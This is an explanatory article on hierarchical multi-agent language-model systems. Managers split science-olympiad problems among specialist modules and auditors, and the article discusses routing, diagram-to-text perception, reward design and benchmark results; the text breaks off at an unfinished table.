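# Multi-agent systems with a manager, specialist modules and auditors for solving scientific problems

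## What a manager, specialist and auditor system is

A manager, specialist and auditor system answers a hard question by calling a language model several times, with a different job for each call. The manager divides up the problem, specialists do tasks such as turning a diagram into text or deriving an answer, and the auditor checks the derivation for mistakes. Developers have built these systems mainly for problems like those in science olympiads, which combine prose, figures and calculation, and where an early mistake can make the final answer wrong. A simpler approach is to give the same model the whole problem at once. Researchers disagree about how often dividing the work gives better results, and much of the disagreement is about how much computation the single model should be allowed to use.

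The names of these roles vary from paper to paper. The manager is also called a coordinator, orchestrator or supervisor, and the auditor is also called a verifier, critic, reviewer or inspector. A specialist module is an agent, or a small group of agents, responsible for one kind of sub-task.

### Models, agents and tools

The base model is the language model that powers the agents, whatever their roles. It reads text, and often images, and writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The software normally picks each token with some randomness, so two runs on the same question can give different answers.

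An agent is a language model given one job, with its own instructions, its own inputs and sometimes tools. Specialists can share the same model. *MAPS* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a seven-agent system for science problems with diagrams on OpenAI's GPT-4o alone. The agent that reads diagrams and the agent that criticises solutions differ in their instructions and in the material they receive. A tool is an ordinary program such as a calculator, a code interpreter or a search engine. The model writes a request in an agreed format, and the surrounding software runs the program and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

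Chain-of-thought prompting means getting a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the prompt's example gave only an answer, but wrote 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9 when the example included the reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the method more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models, though it did nothing for small ones. The team also had models print a row of dots in place of the reasoning, to test whether longer output alone would help, and scores were about the same as with answer-only examples. Newer models reason in steps without any examples, so this kind of reasoning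 is now part of the single-model baseline.

A chain of thought draws only on the prompt and what the model has learned. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) alternates reasoning with tool calls. The model writes a thought and then an action, such as a search, receives an observation, and repeats this cycle until it gives a final answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two or more articles, ReAct used a small Wikipedia interface and scored slightly lower than chain of thought (27.4% against 29.4%). In a sample of failures read by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the chain-of-thought failures and none of ReAct's. But faulty reasoning, including loops in which the model repeated the same step, accounted for 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chain of thought.

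That trade-off still shapes designs. In *SciAgent*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) use ReAct for physics, where a solver can stop to inspect a diagram or run a calculation. They avoid it for olympiad mathematics because, they argue, a long deduction fills the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once) before any useful feedback arrives.

### What makes an arrangement hierarchical

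*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) classes a system as single-agent if one model instance does all the perceiving, planning and acting in a single sequence, even if it also uses tools and criticises its own drafts. The paper sorts multi-agent systems by which agents may send messages to which others. In the table, n is the number of agents, k the number of steps each may take per round, r the number of rounds the manager runs, d the number of debate rounds and p the number of rounds of direct messages between agents. The paper gives call counts as orders of growth, so the last column, which assumes three agents, ten steps, two rounds and one round of direct messages, is only an illustration.

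| Arrangement | Who exchanges messages | Model calls, roughly | Illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | No one | k | 10 |
| Independent | Each agent reports to an aggregator at the end | nk + 1 | 31 |
| Decentralised (debate) | Every agent with every other | dnk + 1 | 61 |
| Centralised | The manager with each agent | rnk + r | 62 |
| Hybrid | The manager with each agent, and some agents with each other | rnk + r + p | 63 |

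In the centralised, or hierarchical, arrangement, messages pass through the manager, which assigns each agent's work and determines what happens to the result. The system in this illustration makes six times as many calls as a single agent, so a higher score may come from the extra computing alone. A fair test therefore has to give both the same amount of computing.

SciAgent uses a layered hierarchy in which a Coordinator judges a problem's subject and difficulty and routes it to a Worker System for mathematics, physics, chemistry or general examinations. Each Worker System runs its own sub-agents. Li and colleagues justify this design by arguing that a flat network of equal agents can explore ideas together but has no mechanism for deciding which style of reasoning suits the task. Their argument is reasonable when problems vary a lot, but weaker when every problem is of one kind. In that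 case a fixed program can do the manager's job, as in MAPS, where the Manager follows a predefined sequence.

Hierarchy also loses information, and more computing does not prevent this. A single agent keeps everything it has seen in one running record. Once several agents share the work, as Kim and colleagues point out, the system has to compress that record into messages, which leave some of it out.

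### One problem from graph to answer

In a constructed example of the loss, a graph plots the force on a spring against its extension. The line is straight, runs through the origin and has a marked point at 4.0 N and 0.10 m. The task is to find the period of a 0.40 kg mass oscillating on that spring. The steps follow the pattern that *PhysicsMinions* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) sets out for physics olympiads.

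1. The manager finds a figure in the input and sends it to the perception module.
2. The perception module writes a structured description in JSON, a plain-text format of labelled fields: horizontal axis, extension in metres; vertical axis, force in newtons; straight line through the origin; marked point (0.10, 4.0).
3. The solver receives the question and this description. Hooke's law, F = kx, gives the stiffness k = 4.0 / 0.10 = 40 N/m. The period is T = 2π√(m/k) = 2π√(0.40/40) = 0.63 s.
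4. The auditor checks the units. A newton per metre is a kilogram per second squared, so m/k comes out in seconds squared and its square root in seconds. It then repeats the arithmetic and passes the answer.

If the auditor finds errors, it lists them in a bug report, and the next revision must address them. This cycle repeats until a stopping rule ends it.

If the perception module writes 0.10 cm where the graph shows 0.10 m, the solver correctly converts this to 0.0010 m, gets k = 4,000 N/m and finds T = 0.063 s. The extension is a hundred times too small, so the stiffness is a hundred times too large and the period, which is inversely proportional to the square root of the stiffness, is ten times too short. The answer still passes the units check, because 0.063 s is a time, and repeating the arithmetic finds no error. It even passes a cross-check against the data, because a 0.40 kg mass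 weighs 3.9 N and would stretch a 4,000 N/m spring by 0.098 cm, close to the misread value. Adding solvers would not help, since they would all start from the same false description.

Only a check against the figure catches an error in its structured description. This matters especially in PhysicsMinions, where the solver gets the description instead of the image. Yu and colleagues therefore put an auditor inside the perception stage to look for wrong values and missing elements before solving begins. A later auditor checks units, constants and physical assumptions, and another checks logic and calculation.

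An auditor that passed the 0.063 s answer would be making a false acceptance. A false rejection occurs when an auditor fails a correct answer, such as 0.63 s here, and triggers a revision that may make it worse.

### Spending the computing on one model instead

The simplest alternative is single-model prompting, in which one model receives the whole problem in one call, with or without a request to reason step by step. The model can also misread the graph, but it still has access to the image while it calculates.

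Self-consistency uses more computation because it samples several chains of thought for each question and takes the most common final answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 chains per question. This raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%, with no auditor or additional training. In the spring problem, each sample would read the graph afresh, so if four samples read it in metres and one in centimetres, the method would choose the answer based on metres. The method fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. It also needs answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters, which makes it hard to apply to proofs.

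Best-of-N generates N answers and keeps the one that a selector scores highest. The selector may be a set of software tests, a trained scoring model or another language model, and its mistakes limit what the extra answers can achieve. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out the limit for a simple version in which the selector accepts or rejects each candidate and the system submits one accepted candidate at random. Let p be the chance that a candidate is correct, τ the chance that the selector accepts a correct one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. However many candidates the model produces for that problem, the chance of submitting a correct answer cannot exceed

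τp / (τp + f(1 − p)).

With p = 0.3, τ = 0.9 and f = 0.2, that is 0.27 / 0.41, or 66%. The chance that at least one of twenty candidates is correct is 99.9%.

Pass@k measures the second of those quantities, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call it coverage. To estimate it they draw N samples for a problem, count the c correct ones and compute

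Pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and then average over problems. Suppose 2 samples out of 10 are correct. Pass@1 is 0.20, while Pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78, for the same model and the same ten answers.

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct, but a user receives only one answer, so someone or something must pick the right one. A proof checker can do this for formal proofs, and a test suite does much the same for code, so higher coverage in those fields means more correct answers delivered. Ordinary mathematics and physics questions have no such program. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 on MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, coverage for the small open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the best result from majority voting or a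 scoring model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

The olympiad results show the same gap. PhysicsMinions with the open model Intern-S1 averaged 20.8 points on the theory part of the 2025 International Physics Olympiad, and its Pass@32 score was 26.8. The Pass@32 score would have placed fourth among 406 contestants, but someone running the system once could expect only the average. In their comparison of methods, Yu and colleagues use "Best-of-N" to mean the run with the highest exam score out of N. Picking that run requires the examiners' marks, so it is Pass@k in the sense used here.

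### The tests

Six competitions and benchmarks supply most of the evidence on these systems.

- The International Physics Olympiad (IPhO) is a yearly contest for high-school students in theoretical and experimental physics; at the 2025 event, according to Physics Today's *France hosts 55th International Physics Olympiad* (2025), 37 of them won gold. AI systems sit only the theory problems.
- The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is its counterpart in mathematics, with six problems stated in text that call for proofs.
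- HiPhO is a collection of 13 physics olympiad papers from 2024 and 2025, the IPhO among them, with the medal thresholds for human contestants. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *HiPhO*, give each solution the higher of two marks, one for the final answer and one for the steps. Official marking schemes were available for 7 of the 13 papers, and a language model does the step marking.
- OlympiadBench covers mathematics and physics at olympiad level, in English and Chinese. Its IPhO problems stop at 2021, so models may have met them in training.
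- EMMA tests mathematics, physics and chemistry with questions that combine text and images.
- MathVista asks mathematical and general questions about images.

### Where these systems came from

Chain-of-thought prompting, self-consistency and ReAct all date from 2022, and agents for laboratory science followed. The pioneers listed in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) include Coscientist, which designed and executed a chemical reaction, and ChemCrow, an agent for many kinds of chemical research. Systems for olympiad problems appeared from 2025, starting with MAPS, which uses a fixed sequence of roles. In September 2025 *Physics Supernova* (2025), an agent system built around tools, scored 23.5 out of 30 on that summer's IPhO theory problems, 14th among the 406 contestants. PhysicsMinions appeared the same month, and SciAgent followed in November with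 one coordinator for several sciences. By 2026 the split into manager, worker and critic was familiar enough for Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026) to use it as their example of role assignment in a survey of agentic reasoning. *P1-VL* (2026) then placed a newly trained base model inside PhysicsMinions, and the combination ranked second overall on HiPhO. The new model had already won gold medals in 12 of the 13 exams without the agents, so they could add at most one more.

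## How the manager splits a problem and assigns the parts

In the spring problem, the manager made one easy decision, which was to call the perception module first because the input contained a figure. Harder problems require more decisions. The manager starts with the question, any figures or data files, and a description of the modules it can call. It may have to identify the subject, judge the difficulty, break the question into sub-tasks, put them in order and choose a module for each. When results come back, it decides whether to accept them, call another module or stop. The message it sends to a module is usually an instruction with some of the earlier results, and the module often receives little else.

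Systems differ in how many of these decisions they leave to a language model. In some, developers set the order of work in advance. In others, a model chooses a route once, at the start. The most flexible designs let the manager change its plan as results arrive.

### A fixed order of stages

In MAPS, the division of work is almost entirely fixed in advance. An Interpreter turns the diagram into a caption, an Aligner reconciles the caption with the question and its context, a Scholar adds formulas and background knowledge, and a Solver derives the answer. A Critic then scores the four stages. If every stage gets full marks, the run ends. Otherwise, it returns to the lowest-scoring stage.

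Zhang and colleagues prompt the Manager to decide the order of the agents' outputs and to "adjust the execution priority of steps when necessary". Their published procedure includes no such adjustment. Every problem goes through the same stages in the same order, apart from the jump back.

When the stages run in a fixed order, a problem can't be sent to the wrong one. A fixed order wastes calls when a problem doesn't need every stage, but the waste is probably small in MAPS because the system is meant for problems that combine text with a diagram. Zhang and colleagues removed the Interpreter, the Aligner, the Scholar and the Critic one at a time to find out what each contributes. They never removed the Manager, so the experiment doesn't measure the value of planning.

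### Routing by a prompted model

SciAgent's Coordinator, a language model (Gemini 2.5 Pro by default), picks one of four Worker Systems and gives it an initial plan. The choice has to account for difficulty as well as subject, because two Workers can cover the same subject. For example, an olympiad physics problem should go to the physics Worker, while a mid-level exam question about a circuit should go to the general-exam Worker. The Coordinator leaves most of the splitting to the chosen Worker.

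Li and colleagues call the hierarchy "essential" and "the key enabler of reasoning generality", but they never test a version without the Coordinator or report how often it chooses the right Worker. Their main tests could hardly reveal a routing mistake, since every problem on an IMO paper belongs with the mathematics Worker. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions in many subjects, would test routing better, but they present only worked examples from it and no score. Their only direct comparison with Gemini 2.5 Pro working alone is on a half-point item from the 2024 IPhO. The two answers differ by a factor of two because their derivations start from different forms of the uncertainty principle, so the comparison is not evidence about routing.

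Routing is easier when the form of the data indicates which agent should handle it. *A Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Autonomous Discovery in Geoscientific Data Archives* (Pantiukhin, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2026) describes PANGAEA-GPT, a system for searching and analysing a repository of more than 400,000 Earth-science datasets. A Search Agent finds relevant datasets, and a Supervisor splits the request according to their structure, dimensions and coordinates. It sends multidimensional arrays to an Oceanographer Agent and tables to a DataFrame Agent. Three other agents handle biodiversity measures, plots and the written report.

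In one test, the system compared temperatures from ten moorings in the Fram Strait, between Greenland and Svalbard, with a model reconstruction of the ocean. The Visualization Agent plotted which depths the instruments covered, the DataFrame Agent merged ten files into 135,678 records, and the Oceanographer Agent matched each record to the nearest point in the reconstruction. A file's format is a much more reliable basis for choosing an agent than a guess at difficulty. But format is not always enough, since both the DataFrame Agent and the Ecologist Agent run statistics on tables.

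These tests are better evidence that the workers can finish their tasks than that the Supervisor can plan, because users supplied part of the plan. In a study of microplastics, they asked for the statistical analysis in a separate request, and in one of jellyfish, they chose the longitude that divided the two regions. In a benchmark of 100 queries, Pantiukhin and colleagues' search method averaged 8.14 out of 10, compared with 5.46 when a model translated each query only once. That benchmark tested the Search Agent, which runs before the Supervisor assigns any tasks.

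### Plans that change during the run

A manager that reads results as they arrive can change the remaining work. *From Perception to Autonomous Computational Modeling* (Wilke, 2026) applies this to engineering analysis that starts from a photograph. An orchestrator keeps a checklist of tasks and their status. Between stages, a review step called a quality gate rejects the work, passes it with a warning, or passes it. After a rejection, the orchestrator adds corrective instructions and calls the same agent again, or an earlier one if the fault began there. It can also add tasks, such as extra solver runs when the agent that formulates the problem finds that the loads vary with time.

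The orchestrator also decides how many agents to use. Wilke defines twelve roles, four for perception, five for analysis and three for assessment. For a photograph of a steel bracket, one geometry analyst took over all four perception roles. An uncertainty analyst took over two checking roles, testing whether a different mesh changes the result and comparing the result with analytical bounds. Wilke counts nine agents after these mergers, but the mergers as described leave seven, since the first removes three roles and the second removes two. Merging roles reduces the number of hand-offs where information can be dropped, but it also leaves fewer separate agents to check the work.

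The bracket run produced a mesh of 171,504 nodes, seven simulations and an engineering report in 22 minutes, for about a dollar. This single run shows that the orchestrator can complete the workflow, but not how often it would do so or whether a fixed sequence of steps would have done as well.

Wilke's system updates its agents without retraining the language model. When an engineer corrects the finished report, for example by measuring the actual bracket, the software writes each correction into the relevant agent's memory as a rule to prefer the measured value for similar inputs. It also adds recurring corrections to the agent's instructions. Wilke demonstrates one round of this, does not claim that repeated rounds converge, and has not yet measured a gain.

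### Training a manager to assign roles

Reinforcement learning can train the manager by adjusting its weights so that behaviour that earned a high reward becomes more likely. *OrchMAS* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a small model, Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters), to manage a much larger one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. At each turn, the manager writes a role and a request, the large model answers in that role, and the manager uses the reply to choose the next role and request. The manager creates the roles during the run, which can last up to five turns.

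One question was where the director of the film *A Zed & Two Noughts* was born. The manager asked a "researcher" for the director's name and got Peter Greenaway. It then asked a "clarifier" where Greenaway was born and gave the answer on the third turn. The second request used the answer to the first, so no one could have written it in advance.

The reward has two parts. The first covers format, such as whether each turn contains some reasoning and a proper request. The second covers accuracy and counts only if the whole run passes the format check. A run that fails gets a negative reward. Accuracy is an F1 score, which is twice the number of words shared by the answer and the reference, divided by the total number of words in both. The answer "Newport, Monmouthshire, Wales" scores 2 × 2 / (3 + 2) = 0.8 against the reference "Newport, Wales".

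The training method is a form of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which scores each of several attempts by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the standard deviation. If four attempts earn 0.8, 0.8, 0 and 0, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.4, and the attempts score +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the text of the first two attempts more likely and the text of the other two less likely. Every token in an attempt gets the same score, so training treats useful and useless assignments in the same attempt alike.

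The table gives F1 scores on four of the test sets. 2Wiki questions require combining facts from several articles, PopQA questions each ask for a single fact, GSM8K is the set of grade-school word problems, and DAPO is a harder mathematics set.

| System | 2Wiki | PopQA | GSM8K | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing method | 50.89 | 33.92 | 92.71 | 22.92 |
| OrchMAS | 67.25 | 39.87 | 97.92 | 56.64 |
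| OrchMAS without assigned roles | 50.87 | 13.50 | 86.67 | 16.67 |
| OrchMAS with a single turn | 38.43 | 39.39 | 78.13 | 42.71 |

The gains over competing methods are large, but they may not come from the manager. The competing methods run on Qwen3-4B or GPT-4o-mini. GPT-OSS-120B may be better at these questions than those models even without a manager, but Feng and colleagues never test it alone.

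The last two rows come closer to measuring the manager's contribution, because they keep the same models and remove part of the manager's job. Extra turns made almost no difference on PopQA, where one lookup can be enough, but a large difference on 2Wiki, where later questions depend on earlier answers. That is the pattern to expect if replanning helps. But the single-turn version scored 78.13 on GSM8K, below the 84.38 that untrained Qwen3-4B scored without help. A system that can call a 120-billion-parameter model should not score lower than the small model on grade-school arithmetic. Removing the extra turns probably damaged something besides planning, so the drops may overstate what the manager contributes.

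### Training a manager to route by difficulty

A reward for each decision gives the manager more precise feedback. In *Iterative Critique-and-Routing Controller for Multi-Agent Systems with Heterogeneous LLMs*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) train a manager to choose among three models of different strengths. In the first of two set-ups, the models have 30, 7 and 1.5 billion parameters. On the first turn, the manager reads a mathematics problem and picks a model. On the next turn, it checks that model's draft and either stops or sends the problem, the draft and its own criticism to a stronger model. A run has at most three turns.

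The reward for a turn is

r = 0.5R + 0.5V − ξ,

where R is 1 if the chosen model solves the problem, V is 1 if the manager judged the previous draft correctly, and ξ is a charge for using the chosen model. The charge is 0.25 for the strongest model, 0.125 for the middle one and nothing for the weakest. R or V is zero on turns where it does not apply. A problem that all three models can solve therefore earns 0.25 if it goes to the strongest, 0.375 if it goes to the middle one and 0.5 if it goes to the weakest.

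The same rule encourages the manager to try a weaker model first on hard problems. If only the strongest model can solve a problem, sending it there at once earns 0.25 and accepting the correct answer earns 0.5, for a total of 0.75. Sending it to the weakest model first earns nothing, but rejecting the wrong draft and passing the problem to the strongest model earns 0.75, and accepting that model's answer earns another 0.5, for a total of 1.25. This suits a system meant to limit the use of its most expensive model, as long as the manager recognises wrong drafts.

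Fang and colleagues also report how well the manager routes when it gets only one try. The table covers 5,000 test problems in the first set-up.

| Weakest model able to solve the problem | Sent to the 1.5B model | Sent to the 7B model | Sent to the 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 2,254 | 302 | 90 |
| 7B | 515 | 394 | 228 |
| 30B | 211 | 330 | 676 |

The manager chose the right model for 3,324 problems (66.5%), while always choosing the weakest model would have been right for 52.9%. In the second set-up, which had a different manager and two different weaker models, the manager chose correctly for 56.8%. In the first set-up, the manager sent 1,056 problems to a model too weak to solve them, so a system with one try could answer at most 79% correctly. With up to three turns, the full system answered 90.1% of the same problems correctly.

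Across seven mathematics benchmarks, the full system averaged 80.5% in the first set-up and 82.3% in the second. Router-R1, an earlier trained router that sent each problem to one model, averaged 69.1% and 66.5%. The strongest model working alone averaged 85.9%, but the full system sent that model fewer than a quarter of its calls. When Fang and colleagues removed the penalty for using the strongest model, so that training rewarded only accuracy, the manager learned to send it every problem.

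### The arithmetic of decomposition

Splitting a problem creates a chain of steps, and one wrong step can spoil the result. If a solution needs ten steps and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole solution succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The main argument for splitting is that the system can check each step before the next one uses it. If a check repairs 60% of the errors, each step succeeds 98% of the time (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60), and the whole solution succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

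The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that repairs introduce no new ones, but both assumptions can be wrong. If errors in different steps tend to occur together, the chain succeeds more than 60% of the time, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. If all ten steps always succeed or fail together, it succeeds 95% of the time. Checking helps less when the checker runs on the same base model as the solver, because it may miss the solver's errors for the same reason the solver made them. If it repairs only 20% of errors, the success rate rises to 96% for each step but only 66% for the whole chain.

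Errors that a check introduces do even more damage, because there are 19 correct steps for every wrong one. The check in the example corrects 3 steps in every 100. If it also introduces errors into just over 3% of the correct steps, the success rate for the whole problem falls back to 60%.

Splitting a problem can also lose information when one module hands work to another. If each of ten hand-offs loses something essential 1% of the time, the 82% falls to about 74%. A single model working through the same ten steps would avoid these losses, but without checks it would stay at 60%. Splitting is worthwhile when the checks recover more than the hand-offs lose, which depends on what the messages contain.

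### What a message leaves out

In the equations that define MAPS, the Solver receives the caption, the Aligner's text and the Scholar's notes, but not the original question or the diagram. The Solver's prompt mentions a question stem and answer options, so the running software may also pass along the question. The prompt doesn't include the diagram either, so the Solver cannot recover a detail that the caption left out.

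OrchMAS can lose information when its manager rewords a problem. The large model receives a role, the earlier exchange and the manager's latest request, so it works on the problem as the manager has phrased it. Suppose the problem is to find a ball's speed just before its second bounce, but the manager requests the speed just before it bounces. The large model could answer that request correctly and still give the wrong speed. In the system of Fang and colleagues, each model the manager calls gets the full problem, but the manager sees only the latest draft, so it cannot compare two drafts that disagree.

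Wilke keeps all the agents' output in a shared JSON record, and each agent can read what all the earlier ones wrote. An agent that estimates uncertainty can then look up what the geometry analyst assumed. The record only grows, which suits a model that can read about a million tokens at once but makes each later call more expensive. Mistakes that a quality gate misses also stay in the record, where every later agent reads them. Wilke traces many agent errors to converting a model's text into structured data, which can produce malformed files, mismatched units or invented values.

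### Why a wrong assignment is hard to undo

The Supervisor in PANGAEA-GPT is a single point of failure because a wrong assignment often produces no error message. If the Supervisor asks for the wrong comparison, the worker can run it without a fault and return a tidy plot. The worker receives only its own part of the request, so it has little to compare the assignment with. Some other mistakes do produce an error message that a worker can use to correct them. In the microplastics test, the system requested surface values from an ocean-data service, and the request failed because the service's top layer is at a depth of 0.494 m. The Oceanographer Agent read the error message and requested that layer instead.

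The same weakness affects SciAgent. If the Coordinator sends an olympiad problem to the general-exam Worker, that Worker will still generate a solution, review it and return an answer. Li and colleagues describe feedback among a Worker's own sub-agents, but no step in which a Worker hands a problem back as misrouted. In the ten-step example, if the manager picks the right Worker 95% of the time and every misrouted problem fails, the success rate drops from 82% to 78%, and better checking inside the Workers would not recover the difference.

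Recovery requires a manager that reviews the work and can reassign it. Wilke's orchestrator can return to an earlier agent when a gate rejects a result, and it refers the problem to a person after five failed attempts. On its second turn, the manager trained by Fang and colleagues rejected 77% of the wrong drafts it saw from the two weaker models, which gave those problems another chance, and it let the other 23% through as final answers. That manager can move a problem only to a stronger model, so if it first sends an easy problem to the strongest one, it has already made the expensive call.

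## How figures and diagrams are turned into text

When a problem includes a figure, many of these systems start by describing the figure in text, even though current base models accept images directly. They do this because models often solve a problem stated in words but fail on the same problem drawn as a figure.

### Why a picture is harder than the same problem in words

In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference with a benchmark of 1,000 physics problems, each in four versions. Level 1 is all text. Level 2 moves the structure of the system, such as the connections in a circuit, into a drawing but leaves the quantities in the text. Level 3 puts the quantities and labels into the drawing too. Level 4 is a single image containing the drawing and a handwritten statement of the problem. Annotators redrew and edited each problem by hand, keeping the physics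 and the answer the same.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Gemini, Claude and the students took a 200-problem subset.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 models | 49.2 | 46.1 | 38.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.4 | 64.1 | 55.8 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.0 | 72.0 | 66.5 | 66.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74.0 | 67.0 | 56.5 | 46.5 |
| 100 Chinese high-school students | 54.0 | 58.5 | 59.5 | 56.0 |

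The average loss is largest, at 7.4 points, between Levels 2 and 3, when a model has to read each value from the drawing and attach it to the right object. In one Level 4 problem about a rotating drum that measures the speed of silver atoms, a model misinterpreted the marked radius and arc and answered about 3,180 m/s instead of 450 m/s. The students did slightly better with drawings than without, so the drawings themselves are clear.

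Of the problems that GPT-5.4 solved at Level 1, it solved 64.8% at Level 4. The image accounts for only part of this drop, because answers vary from run to run and a second attempt at the Level 1 text would also have failed on some of those problems.

Misreading explains only part of the difficulty models have with images. A model's language component receives text directly, but a separate vision encoder first compresses an image into tokens. *Seeing Isn't Enough* (2026) tested whether models lose accuracy while reading an image or afterwards. It turned text problems into pictures of the same text, had models copy the words out, and compared answers based on the copy with answers given straight from the picture. The models could recover the problem from the picture and solve it as text, yet they did worse when they reasoned directly from the picture.

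Based on seven models and seven benchmarks, *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) offers the explanation that models are far less likely to write out their reasoning step by step when the input is visual. The extra length of an image input does not seem to be the cause. In *TokenSwap* (2026), adding blank white images to a text problem changed accuracy by no more than one point, while replacing a single concept in the text with a picture lowered it by 13.5 points. The gap was smaller for models trained to reason at length, and rewording the prompt did not reduce it.

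These findings suggest that a perception module should turn the figure into text, because the solver reasons best in that form. It should also check the text against the image, which can catch misread values before they are used in calculations.

### Inspector, Introspector and Verifier

PhysicsMinions turns figures into text with a group of three agents called the Visual Studio. The Inspector first does a coarse scan to identify the figure's purpose, count any subfigures and assign each one a type: plot, free-body diagram, circuit, optical diagram, waveform, table, schematic, photograph of an object, or other. It then extracts details according to rules for that type. For a circuit, it lists the components, their values, polarities and connections. For a free-body diagram, it lists the objects and the forces on them, with directions.

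The rules for plots are the most detailed. The Inspector records each axis's label, unit, range, scale and labelled ticks. For each curve, it records the colour, line style and general trend, along with values at the start, the end and every labelled tick on the horizontal axis. If it can't read a value, it must write "unknown" instead of guessing. It also lists peaks, valleys, intercepts and crossings, each with coordinates and a confidence of high, medium or low. It writes all this as JSON with fixed field names so that later agents can find each item.

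The Introspector looks at the image again and writes an improved version in the same format. The Verifier then compares the description with the image, checking the theme, elements, data and labels. For each fault, it reports what is in the image, what is in the description and how confident it is in the objection. The Introspector revises the description and resubmits it. By default, a description must pass twice in a row before it goes to the solver. The solver also receives the problem statement, but not the image.

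Yu and colleagues' published instructions for the Verifier contain two contradictions. The permitted error in a plotted value is one-twentieth of the smallest tick spacing in one place and one-tenth in another. More seriously, the Verifier is told to write "yes" on the line that records whether the description is correct if it finds any error, although the rest of the prompt uses "no" to mark an error. A model that followed that line literally would pass faulty descriptions. Models often follow muddled instructions as intended, but Yu and colleagues don't report how often the Verifier is right.

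The paper compares the Visual Studio's JSON descriptions with raw images, using Intern-S1 on the theory problems of the 2025 IPhO. The system scored higher when the solver worked from the descriptions. The paper attributes the difference to the explicit values in the descriptions, which the solver would otherwise have to extract from the images. The test covered one exam and one base model, and did not include a solver that received both the description and the image.

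The full system's scores by type of figure are a reason for caution. The table shows the average percentage of marks on seven olympiad papers for the base model alone and with PhysicsMinions.

| Base model | Text only | Illustration | Figure with variables | Data figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Thinking | 81 → 91 | 66 → 77 | 68 → 76 | 67 → 73 |
| Intern-S1 | 80 → 90 | 63 → 74 | 57 → 64 | 48 → 63 |
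| InternVL3.5-241B | 69 → 88 | 49 → 72 | 45 → 63 | 47 → 62 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 58 → 70 | 36 → 44 | 37 → 41 | 34 → 41 |

The Visual Studio can't help with text-only problems, yet scores there rose by 10 to 19 points, compared with 6 to 15 on problems with data figures. Much of the improvement must therefore come from the other agents. The gap between text and figures, measured between the first and last columns, narrowed from 32 points to 27 for Intern-S1 but widened by 4 or 5 points for the other three models, which suggests that the Visual Studio isn't closing it for them. The columns contain different problems, so the size of the gap partly reflects their difficulty, but that doesn't explain why it grew. Intern-S1 is also the model in the raw-image comparison, so the benefit there may not carry over to other models.

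Yu and colleagues also describe a failure on a 2025 IPhO question that asks for the horizontal positions of three peaks on a curve. PhysicsMinions did better than a single model, reading two positions correctly, but got the third wrong. The Verifier had the image but did not get the error corrected. It runs on the same base model as the Inspector and may have misread the peak in the same way.

Yu and colleagues tried ten tools for describing images or extracting data from charts, and most did worse than Gemini alone. Only WebPlotDigitizer got everything right, but a person has to calibrate the axes and select the points.

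### Cropping, copying and redrawing

The perception module that won the SeePhys Pro challenge at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) does more of its work in separate steps. For a Level 4 problem, where everything is in one image, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash does every step except the second (Kwak, Jo and colleagues, 2026, *Multi-Agent Debate and Visual Information Extraction for SeePhys Pro*).

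1. **Crop.** The model proposes a straight line that separates the problem statement from the diagram. It does this three times, and the software takes the majority choice of direction and side and the median position. The software draws the line in red on the image and asks the model whether the split is clean. If the line cuts through something, the model specifies which way to move it and how far, for up to five rounds.
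2. **Clean the diagram.** Ordinary image-processing code trims the margins, whitens the background and sharpens the lines. The team avoided a generative image editor because it might alter the content.
3. **Copy the text.** The model transcribes the problem statement, with formulas in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. If the output contains remarks about the task as well as the problem, the software tries again with a different amount of randomness.
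4. **Redraw the diagram as code.** The model writes the diagram in SVG, a text format that specifies lines, circles and labels by their coordinates. This keeps relationships that a prose caption can easily drop, such as which label belongs to which wire.
5. **Rewrite the problem.** The model combines the figure and the text into one prose statement for a reader who cannot see the image. It must copy every number exactly, add no physical assumptions, and mark anything illegible as unclear. One of the warnings in the prompt is that "3 s" must not become "35".

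The crop check can be reliable because the question is simple and the red line makes any mistake visible. A bad crop would be hard to repair later because the text-copying step would not receive the missing words. Level 3 problems skip the first three steps, and Level 2 problems need only the rewriting. Three models from different companies then solve the problem.

Kwak and colleagues varied the extraction and kept the solving stage fixed. Each level has 200 problems.

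| Level | What the solvers received | Correct |
|---|---|---|
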